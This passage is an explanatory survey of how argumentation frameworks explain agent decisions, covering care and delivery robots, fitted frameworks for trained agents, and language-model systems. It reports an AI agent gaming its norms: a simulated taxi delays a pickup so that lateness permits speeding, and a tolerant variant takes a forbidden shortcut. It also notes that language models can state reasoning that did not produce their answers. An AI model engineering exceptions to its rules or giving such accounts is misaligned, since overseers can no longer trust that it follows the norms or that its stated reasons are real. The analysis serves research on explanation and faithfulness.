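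| Action not taken | Grounded semantics | Preferred semantics |
|---|---|---|
| Charging, when the robot can warn the patient | defeated | defeated |
| Sending the patient home without medication | undecided | defeated |
| Seeking a task, when it ties with charging | undecided | defensible but not picked |

An explainer can also look only at the extension that the agent selected. Seeking a task then appears to be defeated, because X14 attacks it and is in that extension. The same tie can therefore look like an unresolved conflict, a free choice or a clear win for charging. The arguments are identical in all three versions, and the person who receives the explanation cannot tell that someone chose which version to present.

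No semantics is right for every purpose. Kampik and Gabbay give the example of two witnesses who contradict each other. In some legal settings it makes sense to dismiss both statements, and in others to consider each and then choose one. An explanation should therefore state the policy behind its semantics in plain words, such as "I rule an option out only when nothing disputes the objection to it". Sometimes the choice of semantics has no effect, and *When Stable and Preferred Semantics Agree* (2026) studies this for those two semantics.

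Knowing that several actions are defensible also gives people little information about how they differ. *Diversity of Extensions in Abstract Argumentation* gives the example of a doctor who can start treatment X, start treatment Y, or wait for more data. All three options are credulously accepted, but by comparing whole stable extensions, the doctor can see that those for the two treatments share no arguments, while the one for waiting shares at least one with each.

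### When no action is defensible

The care robot's clauses can also leave it with no defensible action at all. Suppose it has three actions, which score 0 on every duty except these two:

| Action | Maintain readiness | Do good |
|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 2 | 0 |
| Talk to the patient | 0 | 1 |
| Take the patient for a walk | −2 | 2 |

These scores are invented, and the robot's decision tree may never produce them, but they are within the permitted range. The clauses rank the actions in a circle:

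- Recharging ranks above walking under u9, because it is better by 4 on readiness and worse by only 2 on doing good.
- Walking ranks above talking under u4, because it is better by 1 on doing good and worse by only 2 on readiness.
- Talking ranks above recharging under u4, by the same margins.

No clause supports any of the reverse rankings. Each comparison becomes an argument that attacks the next, so the three form a cycle like the one between P, Q and R in the first section. For example, the argument that recharging is better than walking attacks the argument that walking is better than talking, because the second argument assumes that the consequences of walking are acceptable. The empty set is the only admissible set, so all three actions are undecided under grounded and preferred semantics, and there is no stable extension.

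In this case the explanation has to be about the conflict. Work in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2022) calls a framework unresolvable if its only admissible set is the empty set, and looks for a set of arguments that is unresolvable on its own. Finding that set, here the three comparisons, would help a designer repair the clauses, but the patient is more likely to want to know what the robot did in the end and why.

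Kampik and Gabbay give a simpler example of why an agent cannot stop at "undecided". One weather report predicts rain and another predicts no rain, and the prediction of no rain attacks the argument for taking an umbrella. Under grounded semantics, all three arguments are undecided. They conclude that an agent may leave its beliefs undecided but must eventually commit to an action. Leaving the umbrella at home is also an action, even though no argument in the framework represents it. Similarly, a care robot that waits until its arguments are decided has chosen to wait, and its explanation should cover that choice.

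### Showing where the agent had a choice

When there are multiple extensions, an agent can rely only on sceptically accepted arguments, but these may be unable to defend themselves. For example, the argument for monitoring the patient needs the argument for one of the two drugs to defend it. Dauphin, Cramer and van der Torre (2018), in *Abstract and Concrete Decision Graphs for Choosing Extensions of Argumentation Frameworks*, therefore study how an agent reaches a single extension.

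A graph can represent the process by which an agent selects an extension. Each node records the arguments the agent has included or excluded so far, and the end points are the extensions. A *decision step* rules out at least one extension that was still possible, while a *reasoning step* only fills in what earlier decisions already imply. The agent's *decision points* are the nodes where it cannot continue without a decision step.

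The robot with the parcel had four preferred extensions, depending on whether the meeting was cancelled (C) or going ahead (D), and on whether the request was about another parcel (F) or this one (G). One possible graph starts with the meeting:

1. If the robot accepts C, reasoning adds A, the argument for going in, and excludes B and D. The robot still has to choose between F and G, but it goes in either way.
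2. If the robot accepts D, the choice between F and G determines whether it goes in.

An explanation based on this graph can show which decision mattered. On the path through C, the robot goes in because it believes the calendar, and its view of the request makes no difference.

Dauphin and colleagues also define a graph that shows every decision. In the parcel example, one path starts by including A and excluding B, which rules out only the extension {B, D, F}. On this path, the robot decides to go in before it settles the facts about the meeting. Dauphin and colleagues propose a principle against this: if one argument can affect a second but the second cannot affect the first, an agent should not decide about the second before the first. They show that their most detailed graph violates this principle under several semantics, including complete and preferred.

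A decision graph shows where an agent has a choice but not why it chose as it did. For the tie between charging and seeking a task, the graph has one decision point with two outcomes. Dauphin and colleagues deliberately favour no method of choosing, and they leave open whether their graphs could support decisions about actions.

A later method can mark the tie in the explanation itself. In Bengel and Thimm (2025), in *Sequence Explanations for Acceptance in Abstract Argumentation*, each step accepts a smallest non-empty admissible set and then removes that set and everything it attacks. A step is *challenged* if another such set attacks it. The sequence for charging is:

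1. Accept X14, the argument that charging is better than seeking a task. X7 challenges this step.
2. Accept X1, the argument for charging, which now has no attackers.

The sequence for seeking a task is the same with the two actions swapped. An explainer can see from the challenged step exactly where the robot had a free choice. Bengel and Thimm also define a *grounded explanation*, in which nothing may attack any step. Neither action has one.

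They also add the counterarguments and grade them as strong or weak. If the parcel robot accepts C and then A, it rejects D and B at the first step. D is a strong counterargument because it attacks C and has to be countered, while B is weak because it does not attack C. These labels describe the steps correctly, but an explainer should not tell the people in the room that B is weak, since B, the interruption to their meeting, is the main objection to going in.

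Xia and Bowers (2025), in *AF-XRAY*, treat the choice as setting aside an objection. Their program finds the smallest sets of attacks that must be temporarily suspended for the grounded extension to settle every argument. In a property case about hunting, the argument that pursuing an animal is not enough to own it and the argument that physically seizing it is not necessary attack each other. Suspending either attack settles the case. For the care robot, suspending X7's attack on X14 leads to charging. The robot could then report that it charged because it disregarded the extra good it would have done by seeking a task, but it would still need a reason for disregarding it.

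### Can a new option reverse the choice?

If the care robot can only recharge or take the patient for a walk, it recharges. When talking also becomes possible, it no longer accepts recharging, although nothing about recharging or walking has changed. *Abstract Argumentation and the Rational Man* (Kampik and Nieves, 2019) uses the same pattern to argue that argumentation can be economically irrational. In its example, *a* attacks *b*, so the agent accepts {*a*}. Another agent then adds *c*, which attacks *a* and is attacked by *b*, and the first agent accepts nothing. If accepting a set means preferring it to the alternatives, adding *c* reversed the agent's preference for {*a*} over the empty set.

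Kampik and Gabbay use the term *reference independence* for the principle that an agent's choice should stay the same if its set of options grows and it still chooses only from the old ones. In their example of a violation, someone chooses coffee over tea, but switches to tea when juice is also on offer.

A small framework can produce that reversal. Suppose the arguments for coffee and tea attack each other, and the agent picks coffee. Then an argument for juice is added. It attacks coffee, and tea attacks it. Coffee cannot defend itself against juice, so {*tea*} is now the only preferred extension. The agent switches from coffee to tea because juice was added, even though it rejects juice. Kampik and Nieves warn that another agent could exploit this to alter a decision without openly changing the original options.

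People also make such reversals. Kampik and Nieves describe a study by Doyle and colleagues in a grocery store that sold two brands of baked beans in cans of the same size. The cheaper brand had 19 per cent of sales. When the store added a smaller can of that brand at the same price as the larger one, the brand's share rose to 33 per cent, although hardly anyone bought the smaller can.

One reply is that a new option can carry information about the old ones. The original may look like good value next to the small can. In the drinks example, coffee loses to juice and juice loses to tea, which is arguably a reason to prefer tea to coffee. The reversal is then reasonable, but the explanation has to mention juice, even though the agent rejected it.

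Another reply, for the care robot, is that recharging becomes undecided rather than defeated when talking becomes possible, so the robot has lost its reason to recharge but has not acquired a preference for doing nothing. Kampik and Nieves deliberately treat undecided and defeated arguments alike because they assume that the agent must commit itself. The distinction answers much of their concern when the arguments are about beliefs, but it helps less with actions because the robot must still do something.

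Changing the semantics can also help. All four of Dung's semantics can violate reference independence, but *naive semantics*, which selects the maximal conflict-free sets, satisfies it. CF2 semantics, which works through a framework one group of mutually connected arguments at a time, satisfies a weak form of the principle. In the cycle of *a*, *b* and *c*, both semantics accept {*a*} as one of three options, so the agent can keep its original choice, but it then accepts *a* without any defence against *c*.

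Alternatively, designers can restrict which arguments an agent may add. Kampik and Nieves show that many semantics satisfy the principle if new arguments create no cycles and no attacks that originate from cycles, but they acknowledge this is a severe restriction. Kampik and Gabbay suggest borrowing the burden of persuasion from law, so that a new argument needs extra support before it can displace an earlier conclusion.

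A requirement to be consistent can also encourage people to invent reasons. Kampik and Gabbay recall that the football coach José Mourinho once ruled out working for Tottenham because he loved the fans of his club, Chelsea. When he later joined Tottenham and a journalist asked what had changed, he said that was before Chelsea sacked him. In Kampik and Gabbay's model, adding this argument makes his two choices formally consistent, even if he thought of it only when the journalist asked. In *Explaining Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón address such changes more directly, by asking which change in an agent's information accounts for the change in its conclusion.

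### How quickly can an agent answer?

The semantics also determine how much computation an explanation may need. The standard worst-case results for finite frameworks are:

| Semantics | Is the argument in at least one extension? | Is it in every extension? |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Stable | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Preferred | NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

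The grounded extension is fast to compute because a program never has to try alternatives. Each round before the last adds at least one argument, so a framework with 1,000 arguments needs at most 1,000 rounds that add arguments. A well-designed program takes time proportional to the number of arguments and attacks.

Under preferred semantics, a program can quickly check whether a proposed set is admissible and contains a given argument. Deciding whether such a set exists is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for every framework. There can also be very many extensions. Twenty separate pairs of mutually attacking arguments produce 2²⁰ preferred extensions, more than a million.

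Sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics is harder still. To refute it, a program has to find a preferred extension that lacks the argument. Checking that a candidate is preferred can itself be hard, because the program has to rule out every larger admissible set that contains it. A stable extension is easier to check, because the program only has to look at individual attacks.

These are worst cases, and many agents will never encounter them. The care robot has six actions, so there are only 30 ordered pairs to compare. If a framework has no cycles, the grounded calculation gives the answer for all four semantics. For harder frameworks, developers have built specialised programs, and *Design and Results of the Second International Competition on Computational Models* (2019) describes a contest between them.

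An agent that has to answer quickly can compute the grounded extension first, because every argument in it is also in every preferred extension. If that does not settle the choice, the agent can search for an admissible set that supports the action it took, since one such set is enough to show that the action was defensible. To claim that the alternative was not defensible, the agent would have to show that no admissible set contains the argument for it. If it runs out of time, it can report only that it found no defence for the alternative.

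## Does the framework show what actually drove the agent?

All the definitions of explanation so far start from a framework. They select arguments from it, but they cannot show that those arguments had anything to do with the agent's choice. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation reports what produced the decision. It depends on how the framework is connected to the agent, and there are four main possibilities:

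- The framework makes the decision.
- Another procedure makes the decision, and a proof shows that the framework returns the same choice.
- Someone fits the framework to a record of what the agent did.
- The framework judges the agent's actions while the agent is learning.

Rago, Čyras and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentation and Machine Learning*, survey many systems that combine the two fields. They find that work on learning agents tends to use simulations in simple environments, as do the experiments described here.

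### When the framework makes the decision

The delivery robot chooses its route by computing which arguments survive, and in a path-sharing game the players' dialogue determines who yields. For agents like these, a complete record of the calculation is a faithful explanation. If the agent used a ranking of values or tossed a coin to break a tie, the record must include that.

Rago and colleagues describe a more complicated case, a method by Ayoobi and colleagues in which the agent learns its own arguments from the features of past situations and the actions that worked best there. The grounded extension of one framework normally contains exactly one of those actions, and the agent takes it. If that framework leaves the conflict between actions unresolved, the agent turns to a second one, where it weighs the learned support for each action against the learned attacks on it. An explanation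 based on the grounded extension is therefore faithful only for decisions made with the first framework, so the agent needs to record which framework it used.

A faithful explanation can contain a falsehood. If a faulty sensor reports that a wet floor is dry, the delivery robot takes the short route because of *Dry*. An explanation that cites *Dry* is faithful, even though *Dry* is false.

### What the care robot's proof establishes

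The care robot sorts its actions and does not compute an extension. Liao and colleagues justify using a framework to explain its choices by proving that an action can come first in the robot's ordering exactly when it is accepted in at least one extension. They call this soundness and completeness. Ties are an exception under grounded semantics, as we saw, and the proof also has two gaps that affect the other semantics.

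One gap is the assumption that the action at the top of the list ranks directly above every other action. In the earlier example, recharging ranked above walking, walking above talking, and talking above recharging. Any of the three can head a list in which each action ranks above the next, but the framework accepts none of them.

The other gap concerns reinstatement. Suppose we change one score in that example, so that recharging scores −1 on doing good instead of 0:

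| Action | Maintain readiness | Do good |
|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 2 | −1 |
| Talk to the patient | 0 | 1 |
| Take the patient for a walk | −2 | 2 |

Clause u4 still ranks walking above talking and talking above recharging. No clause now directly ranks walking against recharging. Walking is worse than recharging by 4 on readiness, and u4 allows a loss of only 3. Recharging is worse than walking by 3 on doing good, and u9 allows a loss of only 2. The only order consistent with u4's rankings is walk, talk, recharge, so the robot takes the patient for a walk.

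The framework's grounded extension instead accepts both walking and recharging, even though recharging came last in the robot's ordering. The only attack on recharging comes from the argument that talking is better, which assumes that the consequences of talking are acceptable. The argument that walking is better than talking attacks that assumption and is itself unattacked, so the attack on recharging fails.

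Reinstatement made sense in the drug debate because doubts about the trial removed the only objection to D1. It does not make sense here, because even if walking is better than talking, that does not make recharging better than talking.

Except for ties under grounded semantics, the result holds if every action has an argument, the clauses rank every pair of actions in at least one direction, and the ranking is transitive. It holds in the published example because warning ranks directly above all five alternatives.

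Even where the result holds, it shows only that the two procedures return the same choice, which they may reach by different steps. Six actions form 15 pairs, and an efficient sorting routine compares only some of them and infers the order of the rest. If the robot finds that warning ranks above notifying and notifying above charging, it may never compare warning with charging. X5, the argument that explains why the robot did not charge, would then describe a comparison the robot did not make.

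The framework also takes as given scores and clauses that come from outside it. If the decision tree wrongly scored a warning as preventing harm, the explanation would repeat the error, and the patient could not detect it from the explanation. However, the explanation's premises are the robot's actual inputs to the final ranking. If someone built a framework from the robot's behaviour alone, its premises might not match those inputs.

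### Fitting a framework to a trained agent

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Many such agents store what they learn in a neural network, which contains no readable reasons. *MARLeME* (Kazhdan, Shams and Liò, 2020) presents a software library that fits a readable model, in this case a value-based argumentation framework, to the agent's record of states and actions.

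The user supplies the arguments, each of the form "if this condition holds, this agent should take that action". The user also supplies the rule for attacks. Two arguments attack each other if they recommend different actions to the same agent, or the same action to different agents. The program learns only how to rank the arguments:

1. For each recorded state, it finds the arguments whose conditions hold.
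2. It separates the arguments that recommended what the agent did from those that recommended something else.
3. It gives each argument in the first group one point over each argument in the second.
4. It discards preferences with too few points, then sorts the arguments into a single order that respects the remaining preferences. Where the data leave the order open, it uses a default order from the user.

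To choose an action, the fitted model builds a framework from the arguments that apply, uses the ranking to decide which attacks succeed, and computes the grounded extension.

Kazhdan and colleagues measure *fidelity*, which is how often the fitted model chooses the same action as the agent. They tested two tasks:

| Trained agent | Arguments supplied | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 1,200 | 0.93 |
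| Takeaway, taker 1 | 51 | 0.86 |
| Takeaway, taker 2 | 51 | 0.68 |
| Takeaway, taker 3 | 51 | 0.84 |

In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to rock back and forth because its engine is too weak to drive it straight up the hill. The researchers divided position and velocity into 20 ranges each. For each of the 400 combinations, they wrote one argument for pushing left, one for pushing right and one for not pushing.

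Only three arguments apply in any state, so the fitted model amounts to a table with one action for each combination of arguments. It can reproduce most of the car's behaviour, but an argument such as "push left at this position and velocity" leaves out the car's need for momentum. Someone who wants to know why the car drives away from its goal would learn very little from the model.

In Takeaway, a simulated football game, three takers try to win the ball from four keepers. The arguments here are more informative and come from earlier work by Gao and Toni on learning in the same game. One argument is that the taker closest to the ball holder should tackle. The others are for marking a keeper who is in the open, far from all the takers, or closest to the taker by distance or by angle.

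Tackling ranked highest for all three takers. The next four arguments all concerned keeper 3 for taker 2 and keeper 4 for taker 3, while those for taker 1 were split between keepers 2 and 3. Kazhdan and colleagues conclude that the takers had specialised roles, which is a useful hypothesis about how the team plays. The evidence is weakest for taker 2, because its model chose a different action from the taker's in about a third of decisions. Kazhdan and colleagues suggest that a larger set of arguments might improve the fit.

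Kazhdan and colleagues also replaced the trained agents with the fitted models. The takers' average episode length rose from 9.55 to 10.71 seconds, which is worse because takers try to win the ball quickly. Mountain Car episodes shortened from 55.3 to 2.96 milliseconds, which the researchers attribute to the simpler model's faster computation. Once a fitted model replaces the agent, the framework's explanations are faithful because the framework makes the decisions, but they explain the replacement rather than the original agent.

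### High fidelity with the wrong reasons

Suppose a trained delivery robot makes 100 trips, and the floor of the short route is wet on 40 of them. A cleaner puts out a warning sign on 38 of those 40 trips and on no others. The robot has learned to avoid the sign and does not detect water.

We now fit a framework in which *Long* recommends the long route when the floor is wet. The framework predicts the long route on 40 of 100 trips, and the robot takes it on 38 of those. They agree on the other 60 trips, so fidelity is 0.98. Yet "it took the long route because the floor was wet" is wrong every time, because the robot's choice depends on the cleaner's sign. If the cleaner stops using the sign, the robot will take the short route on every trip, and fidelity will drop to 0.60.

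The sign is missing from the explanation because nobody supplied an argument about it. Supplying more arguments helps only if the data can be used to tell them apart. In Takeaway, keeper 3 may be both in the open and closest to taker 2, and each fact supports an argument for marking that keeper. Whenever both arguments apply, either both match what the taker did or neither does, so the program never gives one a point over the other. Their order comes from comparisons with other arguments or from the user's default, so it is weak evidence about which fact mattered to the taker.

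A fidelity score also needs a baseline. If an agent takes the same action 80 per cent of the time, a model that always predicts that action has a fidelity of 0.80. Kazhdan and colleagues do not report such a baseline or state whether the 1,000 episodes they used to measure fidelity were separate from those they used for fitting.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes more detailed measures for models made of logical rules. Its *activation rate* measures how well the rules match the agent's behaviour for each action separately, which can reveal a poor fit that an average would hide. But the method also starts from user-defined features, so it too would miss the sign if nobody had included it.

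The problem is not limited to fitted frameworks, since a language model can also state reasoning that did not produce its answer.

### Learning the attacks from data

MARLeME learns the ranking of arguments but not which arguments attack which. ARIA, an algorithm from Alcaraz's (2026) doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, learns the attacks as well. Each argument is a feature with a particular value, such as "the number of seats is five or more". A special *target* argument represents the decision, and the model predicts that decision when the grounded extension contains the target. Another special argument attacks the target, so any feature that attacks this argument counts in favour of the decision.

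ARIA starts with the target alone and searches through graphs that differ by one attack. It chooses the graph with the fewest wrong predictions and breaks ties by choosing the one with the fewest attacks. To explain a particular case, it keeps only the features that hold in that case and finds the target's defenders, as in Borg and Bex's definition.

Alcaraz trained ARIA on 70 per cent of each data set and tested it on the rest, averaging over ten runs. One variant also lets arguments support each other. The comparison is a support vector machine, a standard classifier that does not produce a graph of reasons:

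| Data set | Support vector machine | ARIA | ARIA with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional votes | 95.6% | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| Breast cancer | 95.1% | 94.4% | 94.3% |
| Heart disease | 57.8% | 79.3% | 70.7% |
| Iris flowers | 96.0% | 93.3% | 93.5% |
| Wine | 99.1% | 91.7% | 96.7% |
| Thyroid disease | 93.5% | 94.3% | 97.0% |

A readable graph can therefore predict about as well as an ordinary classifier on most of these small data sets. But accuracy is the same as fidelity only when the labels are an agent's decisions, and many of the labels here are diagnoses, types of wine or species of flower.

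A further test does involve decisions. It uses 200 cases from the Moral Machine experiment, in which people chose whom an autonomous car should spare in an accident. ARIA and the variant with support both reached 98.4 per cent accuracy on the same test cases. In one scenario, the car can spare either two people who are crossing legally or five who are crossing illegally. Both graphs predict that it should spare the two, but they give different explanations:

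- ARIA's explanation is that the two were crossing legally and that the number of children is the same either way.
- The explanation from the variant with support is only that the two were crossing legally.

Alcaraz takes the first explanation to mean that a difference in the number of children could change the decision, but that there is no such difference in this case. In the other graph, nothing can override the legal crossing. The graphs are equally accurate but differ on whether children could matter, so at least one of them misdescribes how people made these choices. ARIA's preference for fewer attacks cannot settle which, because people may have considered more factors than a model needs to predict their choices.

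### When the framework supervises a learner

Alcaraz's main system uses frameworks to train an agent. It builds on three earlier designs: AJAR and Jiminy, which use argumentation, and a learning agent by Neufeld, which tracks violations of norms separately from reward. In AJAR, several judges supervise a reinforcement learner, and each has a framework for one moral value, such as environmental sustainability. After every action, each judge does the following:

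1. It keeps only the arguments that apply in the resulting situation.
2. It computes the grounded extension.
3. It counts the accepted arguments for and against the action and turns the result into a score.

One possible score is the number of arguments in favour divided by the total for and against, so two in favour and one against would give 2/3. If there are none of either, the score is 1/2. AJAR then combines the judges' scores with the reward for the task into a single number. Each framework can explain its judge's score, but the agent receives only the combined number.

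Jiminy advises an agent before the agent acts, and does not involve learning. For a smart home, it might represent the family, the manufacturer and the legal system. It first compares their arguments about what the agent may do. If those arguments do not resolve a conflict, Jiminy combines the parties' norms and knowledge. It applies rules about whose view takes precedence only as a last resort.

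Alcaraz's system, π-NoCCHIO, uses models of stakeholders, as Jiminy does, but it uses them to evaluate the agent after it acts, as in AJAR. It checks one norm at a time, treating the norm as an argument that possible exceptions attack. The agent receives a violation signal of −1 if it has broken a norm that is in the grounded extension, and 0 otherwise.

Alcaraz illustrates this with an autonomous taxi that has stopped on a city road with little traffic, close to an almost empty car park. The part of the framework that decides the speeding norm is a chain:

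- *Norm*: speeding is forbidden.
- *Quiet*: there is no traffic. This attacks *Norm*.
- *City*: no exceptions apply in cities. This attacks *Quiet*.

As in the chain from the drug debate, the last argument reinstates the first, so the norm is in force. The taxi complies because it is not moving. Another norm forbids stopping on the road. Taxis are normally an exception, but the argument that a car park is nearby attacks that exception and reinstates the norm. The taxi has stopped on the road, so it receives −1.

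### Why the taxi drives at 50

Like Neufeld's agent, the taxi learns two values for each action: the reward it can expect and the violations it can expect. In a further example, a customer is waiting near a parking spot, the speed limit is 50 kph, and the taxi has four options:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
| Drive at 30 kph | 40 | 0 |
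| Drive at 50 kph | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 kph | 80 | −1 |

The taxi first keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations, which are driving at 30 and at 50. It then picks the one with the higher expected reward, which is driving at 50.

The frameworks can show why driving at 70 or stopping on the road would violate a norm, but not why the taxi chooses 50 over 30, since neither speed breaks a norm. That choice comes from the learned rewards, because driving more slowly keeps the customer waiting longer and loses the taxi more points.

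The expected violations are also learned estimates. A taxi with a bad estimate might avoid a harmless action, and the framework would show only that the action was permitted. Alcaraz notes that the stakeholder models are no longer needed once training ends. Designers can remove them to protect the stakeholders' private information, and investigators can reconnect them after an accident for hints about what led to the taxi's behaviour. If the framework is absent when the taxi acts, it cannot be part of that decision, although it may have shaped the values behind it.

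The final selection rule can also change the action. Alcaraz describes a more tolerant taxi that considers actions whose expected violations are within a set margin of the best. In one experiment, the strict and tolerant taxis had the same norms and frameworks, but the one that tolerated one violation took a forbidden shortcut across the pavement and earned more reward.

### A taxi that waits until it may speed

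The experiments use a simulated ten-by-ten grid, where the taxi has to pick up a passenger and drive to a building. It can move slowly or fast in four directions. The norms forbid driving onto the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road, though the last two have exceptions. Each taxi trained for two million steps.

In the basic version, the highest possible reward without a violation is 79. The strict taxi committed no violations and scored 77. It lost two points because it could not tell exactly when morning was about to end, and moved back a step instead of picking up its passenger.

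The next version removes the time penalty until the taxi has a passenger. The taxi again committed no violations, and it reached the highest possible reward, 140.5, by delaying the pickup until evening, which begins after 15 steps. A taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counts as late, and lateness is an exception to the speeding norm, so the taxi was then allowed to drive fast.

The rewards show why this was worthwhile. The agent earns 45 points for picking up the passenger from a parking spot and 100 for reaching the building. A total of 140.5 therefore means that it lost 4.5 points on the trip, which matches nine fast steps at half a point each. With nine slow steps, it would have lost 9 points.

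If a passenger asks why the taxi is speeding, the explanation from the framework is that the taxi is late and lateness is an exception to the speed limit. This correctly explains why speeding is permitted, but it also suggests that the taxi is trying to make up for lost time, when it arranged to be late so that it could speed.

Alcaraz calls this behaviour *norm avoidance*. On his definition, an agent is responsible for an exception if another available action would have made it less likely. An explanation could include the statement "I was allowed to speed because I was late, and I was late because I chose to wait." To give this explanation, the agent would have to learn or record its own part in creating the exception, because the framework for the speeding norm represents only the situation after the action.

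### Deleting a reason to see what changes

We can test an explanation more directly by removing a reason and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes as the framework predicts. We delete an argument or a defeat and recompute the extension to get the predicted action. Then we make the corresponding change to the agent or its surroundings and observe what it does. If we changed only the framework, we would learn how the explanation works but not whether it is faithful to the agent.

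We could test the explanation for the delivery robot that avoids the sign by removing the sign while the floor is wet. The fitted framework predicts that the robot will still take the long route, because *Long* does not depend on the sign. The robot would take the short route, so the explanation would fail despite its fidelity of 0.98. As a second check, we could put the sign on a dry floor. The robot would avoid that floor even though the framework treats it as safe.

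The same method can expose a missing argument. Suppose the care robot can only warn or charge, and we delete clause u7 from its principle. This removes the published framework's only argument against charging, so the framework accepts both actions. But the robot still ranks warning first, because clause u10 also puts warning above charging. If we add X12, the missing argument based on u10, the framework predicts this correctly.

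If behaviour stays the same after a deletion, the deleted reason may still have played a part. For example, the cancelled meeting and the recipient's request can each be enough for the parcel robot to go in. Deleting one should then make no difference, while deleting both should keep the robot out. So to test an explanation with backup reasons, we have to delete them together as well as separately.

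It can be hard to remove just one reason from a real situation. If we move keeper 3 further from taker 2 in Takeaway, we may also change the angle between them and how open the keeper is. One solution is to look for pairs of recorded states that differ in only one of these respects. We should also avoid states very unlike any the agent met in training, because it may react to the unfamiliar situation rather than to the missing reason.

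One of Alcaraz's experiments comes close to a deletion test. With a probability of 10 per cent, he kept the speeding norm in force even when lateness would normally have created an exception. The taxi's input included this information. Alcaraz reports observing that the taxi complied, which is evidence that the status of the norm affected its driving. But the taxi had encountered these interventions during training, so the result does not show that it would respond correctly to a new exception.

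For a supervised learner, deleting the lateness exception from the framework changes the taxi's behavior only if we then train the taxi again. The trained taxi no longer consults the framework, so it will still wait for the evening after the deletion. If we retrain it without the exception, speeding will always count as a violation, and the taxi will have no reason to wait.

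## Can argumentation frameworks explain decisions made with language models?

In the systems described so far, people supplied the arguments, or at least the features behind them. A language model, which is a program trained to produce text, can write arguments about almost any question. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, divide the systems that use one into four stages:

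1. *Construction*: the model writes or collects arguments and marks which of them conflict.
2. *Assessment*: the model, or a fixed rule, gives the arguments scores or ranks them.
3. *Evaluation*: a formal semantics calculates which arguments survive, or how strong each one is.
4. *Decision*: the result fixes the answer or informs it.

The fourth stage matters most for explanation. In some systems a fixed rule turns the result into the answer, so anyone can check that step. In others the model takes the graph as input and generates the answer itself, so the answer may not depend on the graph.

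In some systems, the argumentation graph only partly determines the decision. *ARGORA* (2026) builds one graph for each candidate answer and explains results by removing attacks and supports, but a separate model acts as a judge and can override the winner. After an override, the graphs explain only why the overridden answer was ahead. In *ABDA-NL* (2026), by contrast, a symbolic program computes the result, and the language model only translates requests and answers questions about the documents.

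The experiments with frameworks in this section concern checking claims, predicting how debates ended and recommending treatments. None of them involves an agent that carries out actions.

### Strengths instead of all-or-nothing acceptance

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses a fixed rule to decide whether a claim is true. The system builds a *quantitative bipolar argumentation framework*. Unlike in Dung's model, arguments can support as well as attack each other, and each has a *base score* between 0 and 1, which is its strength before the other arguments are taken into account.

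The model writes one argument for the claim and one against it, and may do the same for each of those arguments. It then scores every argument. A formula called DF-QuAD calculates the final strengths, starting from the arguments furthest from the claim. It first combines the strengths of an argument's attackers into a single number:

1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ)

It combines the supporters in the same way. If *b* is the base score, *a* the combined attack and *s* the combined support, the final strength is:

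- b + (1 − b)(s − a) if support is stronger
- b − b(a − s) if attack is stronger
- b if they are equal

In one example from Freedman and colleagues, the system judges the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The supporting argument has a strength of 0.85 and the attacking argument 0.70. If the claim starts at a neutral 0.5, its final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.70) = 0.575. The system then answers "true", as it does for any claim with a final strength above 0.5.

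The published result is 0.75, which the formula gives if the claim starts with a score of about 0.71. With that score, the system would have answered "true" even without the two arguments. An explanation that lists only the arguments would leave out the starting score, which contributed most to the result.

Freedman and colleagues tested argumentation on three sets of claims with seven main models and found its accuracy comparable to asking the model to reason step by step. The claim's starting score made a clear difference. In an extra test on medical claims, GPT-4o with one argument on each side was 83 per cent accurate when the model also scored the claim, but 74 per cent accurate when the claim started with a neutral score. Asking the model directly gave 85 per cent. The more accurate version of the method relies more on a starting score that no argument explains, and this trade-off remains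 relevant even though the models tested are now old.

### What the numbers gain and lose

Numerical strengths let a system represent a weak objection as weak. When the graph has no cycles, they also give a single result, so nobody has to choose between extensions. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* that the calculation may never settle on a value when the graph has cycles.

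The cost is that defence no longer works as it did in Dung's model. In the chain from the drug example, C reinstates A by attacking its only attacker, B. Suppose the base scores are 0.5 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.6 for C:

- B's strength is 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32.
- A's strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.34.

A now falls below the threshold, although it has the same defender. Even if C had a strength of 1, A would only return to its base score of 0.5, because an argument needs support to rise above its base score.

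The result is also no longer a set of arguments that someone could accept together. Two supporting arguments can contradict each other and still both raise the claim's strength. They can also be the same point in different words, and two such arguments with strength 0.6 would still combine to 0.84. A recipient therefore needs to check whether the reasons are really separate.

### Predicting who won a debate

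Han and colleagues test both ways of reaching a decision. Their first method, *Qnt-Arg*, predicts the outcome of a debate by rule:

1. For each speaker, a language model writes an argument for or against the proposed outcome, such as "the For side wins".
2. For each speaker, it writes two more arguments, one supporting and one attacking an argument from the first round.
3. It scores each argument, and separately scores how well the argument supports or attacks its target.
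4. A *decision model*, which returns probabilities for fixed answers instead of text, gives the outcome its starting score.
5. DF-QuAD calculates the final strength, and the method predicts the outcome if this is at least 0.5.

The second round is optional. With it, a debate with eight speakers produces a graph of 25 arguments, including the outcome itself.

The tests cover 2,186 questions from six sources: online arguments, two collections of formal debates, Oxford-style debates with audience votes, US Supreme Court cases, and Wikipedia discussions about deleting articles. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote and scored the arguments, and Perplexity Decider supplied the starting scores.

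| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model answers directly | 74.38% |
| Language model reasons step by step | 75.62% |
| Majority of five answers from the language model | 76.44% |
| Decision model answers directly | 76.99% |
| Argumentative LLMs, two rounds, neutral start | 64.64% |
| Qnt-Arg, one round | 78.32% |
| Qnt-Arg, two rounds | 78.41% |
| Qnt-Arg, two rounds, neutral start | 74.75% |

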